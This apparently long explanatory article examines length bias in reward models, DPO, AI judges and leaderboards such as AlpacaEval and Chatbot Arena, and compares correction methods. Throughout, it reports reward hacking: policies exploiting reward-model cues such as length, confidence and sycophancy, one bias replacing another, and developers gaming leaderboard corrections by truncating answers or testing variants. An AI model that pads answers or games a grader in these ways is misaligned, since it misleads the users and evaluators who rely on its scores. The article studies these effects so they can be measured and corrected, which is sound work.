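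Balancing and ODIN each more than doubled the errors on pairs that the longer answer had won. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive" and treat length as a legitimate reason for the labellers' choices. But they put a pair in this group simply because the longer answer won. Some of those answers may have won through padding, so the extra errors aren't necessarily all failures to recognise a better answer.

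The equal averages also make the loss in accuracy look smaller. The balanced model scores a point higher than the standard one on this measure, so it seems no worse at telling answers apart when length doesn't help. Its overall accuracy fell because length helps predict these labels and the model had stopped using it.

The adaptive method keeps the length output and lets the question decide how much it counts:

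score = Q + w × L

The model learns from the same preference pairs to calculate w from the question alone. A request for a full explanation can get a large w, while a narrow question, such as what makes garlic spicy, can get a small one. This model had the highest accuracy on both measures. When GPT-4o compared policies, the one trained with the adaptive method beat the standard policy in 37% of comparisons and lost in 28%, while ODIN's policy won 28% and lost 31%. GPT-4o may rate longer answers higher, which would help the adaptive policy in its comparison with ODIN's.

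Because w comes from the labels, it reflects when labellers favoured length, not whether they had good reason to. If people always overrate long answers to legal questions, the adaptive method will learn to overrate them too. The adaptive method was more accurate than balancing and ODIN in all five combinations of dataset and model, but more accurate than the standard reward model in only two.

### Penalising length

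A developer can leave the reward model alone and subtract a fixed amount α for every token the policy writes:

R = r − α × length − β log(p_policy / p_start)

In the simple case used earlier to show how a small bonus lengthens answers, where the reward model adds k per token, the rise in mean length becomes:

Δ = (k − α) × s² / β

With k = 0.002 and the other figures as before, a penalty of 0.001 halves the 200-token rise and 0.002 prevents it, but 0.004 makes answers 200 tokens shorter than the starting model's. The best penalty therefore depends on k, which developers don't know. Chen and colleagues point out that the relationship between reward and length also shifts as the policy changes. They found that a length penalty improved the trade-off between length and judged quality, but less than ODIN did. However, they ran fewer experiments with the penalty.

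Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, so the penalty has to go into its loss. DPO treats β log(p_policy / p_start) as an implicit reward. If m is the chosen text's lead in that implicit reward, the penalised version of the loss is:

loss = −log σ[m + α × (length_chosen − length_rejected)]

When the chosen text is longer, the added term accounts for part of its win, so training raises the text's probability less. With α = 0.002, the term is 0.2 if the chosen text is 100 tokens longer and −0.2 if it is 100 tokens shorter, in which case training raises its probability more. Bu and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues (2024), among others, that puts length into the DPO loss.

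### Correcting a finished reward model

Some methods adjust an existing reward model to avoid the expense of retraining. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) needs only a batch of answers and their scores. It assumes that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. It fits a smooth curve to the scores to estimate the bias at each length, then subtracts that bias. If answers of 400 words score 0.6 more on average than answers of 200 words, calibration removes that 0.6, including any part due to better content in the longer answers.

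Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, change the values of selected neurons inside the reward model. They run the model on 500 examples and record how active each neuron is after the last token. They then find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, positively or negatively, and do the same for four other cues: paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the question. When the model scores a new answer, they replace the values of these neurons, which make up less than 2% of the total, with their medians from the 500 examples.

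The table shows the trade-offs as percentage-point changes in accuracy on RM-Bench, the benchmark with concise and elaborate versions of each response. The rows for the neuron edit, calibration and the length penalty are for FsfairX, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The first row, included for comparison, comes from Wang and colleagues, who retrained their 9-billion-parameter model with more weight on some training pairs than others.

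| Method | Correct response more elaborate | Both in the same style | Incorrect response more elaborate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reweighted training pairs | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Length penalty | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 |
| Calibration | −28.8 | −1.6 | +30.3 |
| Neuron edit | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The middle column best measures whether a model recognises correct responses, because style can't help the model there. No method changed that score by more than 1.6 points. The large gains in the last column come with losses in the first, so reweighting and calibration mostly shifted errors from one group to the other. Calibration reversed the bias, and FsfairX then scored 80% when the correct response was plainer and 60% when it was more elaborate.

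Wang and colleagues aimed for this trade-off. They estimated how giving each training pair more weight would affect each group, then chose weights meant to lower accuracy in the first column and raise it in the last. With more detailed targets, accuracy fell by 5.6 points in the first column and rose by 10.2 in the last, and overall accuracy rose by 1.7. But accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 4.3 points.

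The neuron edit avoids the trade-off mainly because it changes so little. When Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to choose training data for a policy, editing the reward model's neurons shortened the policy's answers by only 1%, compared with 21% for the length penalty. On RewardBench, an older benchmark, FsfairX's overall accuracy rose from 86.7% to 89.7% with the penalty, to 90.1% with calibration, and to only 86.8% with the neuron edit. Whether a correction seems worthwhile therefore depends partly on how often the benchmark's longer answers are the better ones.

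### Does another cue take over?

A correction that works on existing texts may still fail once a policy trains against it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that removing one cue can lead the policy to exploit others. Cues such as length, confidence and agreement with the user are correlated, and each partly predicts quality. Correcting for one leaves the reward for the others in place.

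A length penalty can change confidence even if the reward model doesn't care about confidence at all. Hedging takes words, so shorter answers tend to sound more certain. If length and confidence are jointly normal among the starting model's answers, the penalty changes average confidence by:

−α × cov(length, confidence) / β

Suppose confidence has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a correlation of −.3 with length. With the earlier figures for the policy, a penalty of 0.002 raises average confidence by 0.06. If the reward model also scores confident answers higher, training pushes the policy further towards dropping hedges.

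Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a recent Skywork reward model. They subtracted nothing, 4 points or 8 points for every 100 tokens, and ran each setting four times:

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
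| Accuracy on TriviaQA (general knowledge, written answers) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice results would have thought the penalty had worked. Training without a penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

The experiment doesn't show how the length penalty caused the damage. The policy may have exploited the reward model's preference for confidence, or it may just have lost its hedges and some useful reasoning when it had to write less. Training another policy on the length penalty alone, with no reward model, would help separate these explanations. The reward model also belongs to a series whose developers had curated the data to reduce length bias, so a penalty may have been unnecessary.

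Lamparth and colleagues thought shorter answers might also be more sycophantic, meaning that they tell users what they want to hear. They examined 14,375 responses that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. In the training experiment, however, the penalty didn't significantly change sycophancy. So even when two cues are correlated, suppressing one won't necessarily increase the other.

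They also prove that no score on a fixed set of texts can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. They construct four cases with different starting policies but the same test texts, true rewards, reward model and correction, so every test score is identical. After training, the correction is a clean success in the first case, improves quality but increases another bias in the second, substitutes a new bias without improving quality in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth. The proof shows that these outcomes are possible but doesn't establish how common they are.

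In their re-test on five reward models, calibration lowered the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from .32 to .04 on one set of questions. But among answers to the same question, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. On school mathematics, all five favoured longer answers after calibration. When one of the calibrated models picked the best of several mathematical solutions, accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

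Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected reward to train a policy, or at least to select among its answers, and repeating this with at least two different starting models. Developers should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as in correctness. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to rule out that another bias had replaced the one removed. The standard is demanding, and missing evidence doesn't mean the methods failed. Twelve of the works reported better results from trained policies or selected answers, but without the measurements needed to check for other biases.

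### Correcting several cues together

An obvious response is to correct several cues at once. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, cover seven: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Their method changes only the last step of a reward model, which multiplies the internal representation of an answer, h, by a list of weights, w:

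r = w · h + constant

They train a small network to detect each cue in h, using both natural differences between answers and deliberate rewrites, such as longer and shorter versions. For each cue they then find the direction C in which h tends to move as the cue gets stronger, and remove part of the weight in that direction:

new w = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

For example, if w = (3, 1) and C = (1, 0), setting λ to 1 gives (0, 1), so movement along C no longer affects the score. Setting λ to 0.5 gives (1.5, 1). For each cue, Liu and colleagues choose the largest λ that keeps the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a set limit. For a new dataset, the method ranks the cues by how much they influence the scores and corrects the most influential ones. This requires no data on which answers people preferred.

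They built a test, Arena-StyleConflict, from people's votes between chatbot answers. It has 1,000 pairs in which people chose the shorter answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The combined correction raised average accuracy across five reward models from 32.8% to 50.8% on this test, and from 52.5% to 60.8% on the RM-Bench pairs where the incorrect response is more elaborate.

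These gains show that the reward models favour long, formatted answers less than before, but not that they judge quality better. On Arena-StyleConflict, the length baseline scores 0% and always choosing the shorter answer scores 100%. Random guessing would score about 50%, roughly what the corrected models averaged. Both tests leave out pairs in which the more elaborate answer was better, so neither can detect the kind of loss that Bu and colleagues found. The limit on lost accuracy with ordinary pairs offers some protection, but a matching set of the omitted pairs would be a better check.

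The policy results are more convincing. Liu and colleagues trained two policies with one of the reward models, before and after correcting it, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers:

| Policy | Reward model | Mean words | Quality (1–10) | Sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | Before training the policy | 274 | 4.24 | 0.06 |
| | Original | 331 | 4.29 | 0.08 |
| | Corrected | 285 | 4.53 | 0.04 |
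| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training the policy | 301 | 3.85 | 0.06 |
| | Original | 318 | 4.02 | 0.11 |
| | Corrected | 291 | 4.01 | 0.03 |

The corrected reward prevented most or all of the growth in length without increasing sycophancy or noticeably lowering quality. This comes close to the evidence that Lamparth and colleagues ask for, and it counts against the idea that suppressing length must strengthen some other bias. But these results don't include confidence or factual accuracy, the two measures that worsened under the length penalty. A policy could also still exploit a cue other than the seven that were corrected.

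### What would count as success?

The correlation between reward and length is easy to measure, but zero is a poor target when longer answers tend to be better. In the earlier example of careful and careless authors, reaching zero would mean marking down the careful authors.

A better goal is a reward that doesn't change when a text is padded, and this goal needs a different test. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) come close to this goal by seeking a reward that wouldn't change if someone intervened on length. However, their method keeps only the underlying features of a text that are statistically independent of length. If arguments with more reasons were usually longer, the method would discard the number of reasons, so the reward could ignore useful content as well as padding.

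Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, test indifference to length more directly. They take a pair of answers that a reward model has judged and rewrite one to a different length with the same meaning, for example by adding or removing filler. A separate classifier checks that the meaning hasn't changed. They count the original judgement as biased if the model's preference reverses in more than half of the comparisons, which means at least five reversals with eight rewrites.

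Kim and colleagues also use these reversals to retrain the model. If answer A beats B but loses once it is shortened to B's length, they add the shortened pair to the training data with B as the winner. That label comes from the reward model's scores rather than from a person, so it could be wrong if the model misjudges content as well as length.

A reward model that gave every answer the same score would pass a padding test, so a second test must check that the model rewards content. Kim and colleagues create training pairs that would suit this test by making an answer less accurate or less informative while keeping its length about the same. A developer could also add a missing reason or a necessary step and check that the score rises even though the answer gets longer.

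A reward model that ignores padding entirely may be slightly too lenient. A small penalty is reasonable if it only breaks near-ties, unlike the bias against wordy correct solutions that Fein and colleagues found in newer reward models. Developers should also run both tests on answers from the trained policy, because the policy may have learned forms of padding that the original test answers don't contain.

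## How does length affect leaderboards and AI judges?

A chatbot leaderboard ranks language models by how often their answers win comparisons. On some leaderboards people vote between two answers, and on others an AI judge chooses because it is cheaper and faster. Length can influence both people and AI judges. A reward model that favours longer answers affects the policies trained on it, but a popular leaderboard that favours them gives every developer a reason to make models write more.

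### How a prompt changed AlpacaEval's win rates

AlpacaEval is a leaderboard that compares models on 805 instructions chosen to resemble what people typed into an early chatbot demo. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. An AI judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

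AlpacaEval's designers at first left length uncorrected, because people showed similar biases in their data. Once developers were competing for places on the leaderboard, the bias became a bigger problem. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how easily a model could exploit it. They asked models either to answer with as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information. The table shows win rates before and after a correction for length:

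| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Verbose | Verbose, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
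| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |

Before the correction for length, adding one line to the prompt asking for detail raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 64%. Claude 2.1 normally scored just below the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but it overtook both that model and Mixtral when asked for detail.

The correction reduced the spread between the three prompts from 25% of the average win rate to 10%. It worked best for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. For the June 2023 GPT-4, the gap between concise and verbose answers fell only from 13.8 points to 12.2. A model asked for detail may add useful content as well as words, so the remaining gap doesn't necessarily mean the correction failed.

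### Estimating the win rate at equal length

To correct for length, Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ]

The first term is how much stronger the model is than the baseline overall. In the second term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict for this model. The last term accounts for differences in how hard the instructions are (γ) and in how well each model performs on hard ones (ψ).

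The function tanh levels off as the gap grows. A gap of one standard deviation gives 0.76 and a gap of two gives 0.96, so doubling the gap adds little. When the answers are equally long, d is zero and the length term vanishes. The corrected win rate is therefore the average of what is left:

corrected win rate = average of σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ]

The June 2023 GPT-4 shows how large the correction can be. Its answers were on average 56% as long as the baseline's, and its win rate was 15.8% before the correction and 30.2% after it. In odds:

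before: 0.158 / 0.842 = 0.188

after: 0.302 / 0.698 = 0.433

The correction multiplied the odds by 2.3. Since ln 2.3 ≈ 0.83, short answers had accounted for about 0.83 of the model's original deficit of 1.67 on the regression's scale, or half. This is approximate because it treats all instructions alike. The model climbed 20 places on the leaderboard.

The 30.2% is a prediction, since nobody had lengthened the model's answers to match the baseline's. When Dubois and colleagues asked this model for detail, its uncorrected win rate reached only 23.2%. But correcting for length raised that figure too, so the detailed answers were probably still shorter than the baseline's.

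The correction also brought AlpacaEval closer to human votes. Across 38 models, its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, rose from .94 to .98, though this could be chance (p = .07). If the improvement is real, the AI judge had probably been rewarding length more than users did, because Arena's ranking didn't correct for length at the time and so still reflected any preference users had for longer answers.

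Preference-tuned open models dropped the most places when the leaderboard corrected for length. One tuned version of Mistral wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's, and the correction lowered its win rate from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers, though it doesn't show that their developers meant to exploit it.

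### Do newer AI judges still favour length?

Length affects the verdicts of some AI judges, including three of the five that *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested. Tripathi and colleagues found that extra words sway judges more when they compare answers directly than when they score each one alone. A team that relies on an AI judge therefore has to test that model with the prompt it will use.

The NeurIPS trial found that people rate padded reviews more highly. In *WarrantScore*, Mori, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic scores for peer reviews also rise with padding. They took 1,000 reviews from another machine-learning conference, had a language model summarise each one, and added the summary to the end. This raised the average length from 337 words to 572 with almost no new content, so a good scoring method should have given both versions the same score.

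| Score | How it works | Original | Elongated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supported claims | Share of the review's claims that come with evidence | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Warrant rate | How plausibly the evidence supports the claims, according to GPT-5 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| SubstanScore | Supported claims × number of words | 163 | 285 |
| WarrantScore | Warrant rate × number of words | 105 | 175 |
| Trained model | A Llama model trained on people's ratings of reviews | 1.68 | 1.05 |

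SubstanScore and WarrantScore necessarily rose, by 75% and 66%, because both multiply by the number of words. On a set of 50 reviews, that multiplication had raised WarrantScore's correlation with people's ratings from .69, for the warrant rate alone, to .82. But word count alone reached .77, higher than SubstanScore's .70. On a larger set of 509 reviews, word count (.33) also beat WarrantScore (.27). Methods that examine the argument had similar trouble outscoring length alone on UKPConvArg1.

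The trained model scored reviews lower when they were longer, so it hadn't learned the preference for padding that people showed at NeurIPS. That doesn't make it a good judge, because it gave slightly higher scores to reviews that another language model had labelled deficient than to those labelled sufficient.

The warrant rate hardly changed, and it did separate sufficient reviews from deficient ones. GPT-5 rated one link between a claim and its evidence at a time, and the score averages those ratings, so adding text doesn't automatically raise it. This is a promising way to limit the effect of length. The result is little evidence of whether GPT-5 would favour the longer of two whole reviews, because Mori and colleagues didn't ask it to compare whole reviews.

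### Correcting human votes on Arena

Chatbot Arena lets users type a question, shows them answers from two anonymous models, and asks which is better. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model. The organisation behind the site has been called LMSYS, LMArena and now Arena. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

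P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β is a model's score, and each z compares the two answers on one feature: length in tokens, or the number of lists, headers or pieces of bold text. For length:

z = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B), then normalised

Dividing by the total makes the comparison proportional. Before normalising, answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02. The regression estimates the γ coefficients from the votes at the same time as the models' scores:

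| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

If normalising means scaling each feature to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer with a lead of one standard deviation in length has a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal rival. With the same lead in lists instead, its chance is 51%. Formatting looks much more important when length is left out of the analysis, because long answers tend to contain more lists and headers.

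Some models moved a long way in the overall ranking:

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th | 5th | 4th | 4th |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th | 14th | 8th | 10th |
| GPT-4o mini | 6th | 8th | 11th | 11th |
| Grok-2 mini | 6th | 15th | 15th | 18th |

A version of ChatGPT-4o ranked first with and without the controls. Controlling for length alone moved Grok-2 mini down nine places, but it explains little of Claude 3 Opus's rise. How far a model moves depends on both the size of the coefficients and how unusual the model's style is.

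Newer votes on a different site show the same preference for longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from comparisons users make during ordinary conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, which resembles the idea that readers take length as a sign of effort.

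Raw win rates like these exaggerate the effect of length if better models also write more. In a public set of 140,000 Arena votes from 2025, Liu (2026) found that word count was the best predictor of the winner among 11 style features, with a coefficient of 0.58. The coefficient fell to 0.14 among models whose overall win rates were within 5 points of each other. Much of the apparent effect of word count therefore came from stronger models writing longer answers. Arena's regression reduces this problem by giving each model its own score.

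Arena still uses style control, though not for every ranking. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable over time, including in votes from mid-2025. According to LLM Reference's tracking page *Chatbot Arena*, the style-controlled text ranking was still the default view in late October 2026. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

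Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the default for models that search the web went back to the uncorrected formula in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 Arena added terms for two other biases. One corrects for voters favouring the answer on the left in a new kind of comparison. The other corrects for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena's newer leaderboard for AI agents relies less on votes and looks at what users do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt.

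### The Llama 4 entry of April 2025

In April 2025, an "experimental chat version" of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the top of Arena. Meta advertised its score of 1417 in the launch announcement but released a different version to the public. After users raised questions, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) quotes both the announcement and LMArena's statement.

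As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, the name of Meta's entry included the word "Experimental", and Arena's rules didn't expressly forbid customised versions. But Meta didn't mention that the score belonged to a different model from the one people could download. The public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, when LMArena tested it.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, with the questions, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. These records show that the model had a distinctive style, but not how many votes it gained because its answers were longer.

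Later analyses narrow this down only a little. In LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a ranking of 2025 votes without style control still puts the experimental model ninth. The model dropped when Arena controlled for emojis and tone as well as the usual length and formatting, so the drop can't be attributed to length alone. Isolating the effect of length would require shortening the model's answers without changing their tone or content, then collecting new votes.

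Arena's rules are now stricter. The April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires developers who enter an unreleased model to confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the public version differs, Arena removes the entry until it can retest the model.

### Does the correction remove something users want?

Someone who asks how to solve an equation may want to see every step. Writing out the steps makes an answer longer and may also make it more likely to be right, and LMSYS gives this as an example of two effects that style control can't separate. The regression includes the number of tokens but not whether the steps are shown, so the correction can lower the score of a model that always shows them.

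This objection is right about what the corrected score measures. LMSYS hopes that the corrected score is closer to a model's "intrinsic ability", but judging when a question needs a long answer is also an ability. The corrected ranking estimates which model would win if the answers were alike in length and formatting, so it doesn't settle which model gives people the most useful answers.

One argument for the correction is that the uncorrected score has the opposite fault of treating padding as useful. The AlpacaEval results also suggest that correcting an AI judge needn't work against users, because the corrected ranking matched people's uncorrected votes at least as well as the original did. Publishing both rankings, as Arena does, is a sensible compromise. Somebody choosing a chatbot can see from the uncorrected one what people pick. If a model ranks very differently on the two, that is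 a reason to read some of its answers and check whether the extra length is useful.

Another option is to state the desired length in the question. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many questions have no clear right length for an answer, so a judge has no standard to apply. If the instruction sets a limit, an answer that exceeds it fails to follow the instruction, so padding no longer helps. This works for a fixed test like AlpacaEval, but Arena's users write their own questions and seldom set a limit.

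### Optimising for the corrected score

A correction based on ordinary answers can fail once developers try to exploit it. Dubois and colleagues attacked their own method by cutting nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the short answers lost and the normal-length ones won, the regression predicted a high win rate at equal length. The win rate was 3.7% before the correction and 25.9% after it.

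As a defence, Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before attributing them to length. This lowered the inflated figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected win rate. A simpler correction averages the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones. It was much more vulnerable, and the same trick raised its result by 40.8 points.

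A developer could exploit the length-corrected AlpacaEval score by testing a model at several answer lengths and reporting the highest result. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, researchers trained a small Llama 3 model to obey length limits. Its corrected win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length they asked for, and the best setting put it level with the larger Mistral Medium.

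Arena is harder to fool by truncation, because it estimates one length coefficient from everybody's votes instead of a separate one for each model. However, a shared coefficient corrects for the average effect of length, and a developer can aim to beat the average. Using the fitted value of 0.249, suppose a developer lengthens a model's answers by one unit:

| Actual effect on the answer's appeal | Correction | Change in the corrected score |
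| --- | --- | --- |
| +0.40 | −0.249 | +0.151 |
| +0.10 | −0.249 | −0.149 |

In the first row, writing longer answers still raises the model's corrected score. In the second, shortening the answers would raise it, because the larger correction would outweigh the few lost votes. Neither change has to make the answers more accurate. In the first case, the corrected score would rise by the same amount whether the extra words were useful detail or just especially appealing padding.

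Developers can also use cues that the formula leaves out. In Arena's analysis of tone, very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Correcting for length and formatting doesn't address this advantage, and adding a term for tone would still leave other cues, such as confidence, uncorrected. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty in training made answers shorter, but also more confident and less accurate. Leaderboards therefore need to be read alongside tests with known right answers.

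Arena's current rules still allow this kind of optimisation. Developers can test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels, receive the scores and a share of the conversations from Arena, and then release the variant that did best. Arena marks that model's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. The new votes help to correct the score of a variant that was merely lucky, but they help less when a variant won through style, because the new voters are likely to favour the same style.
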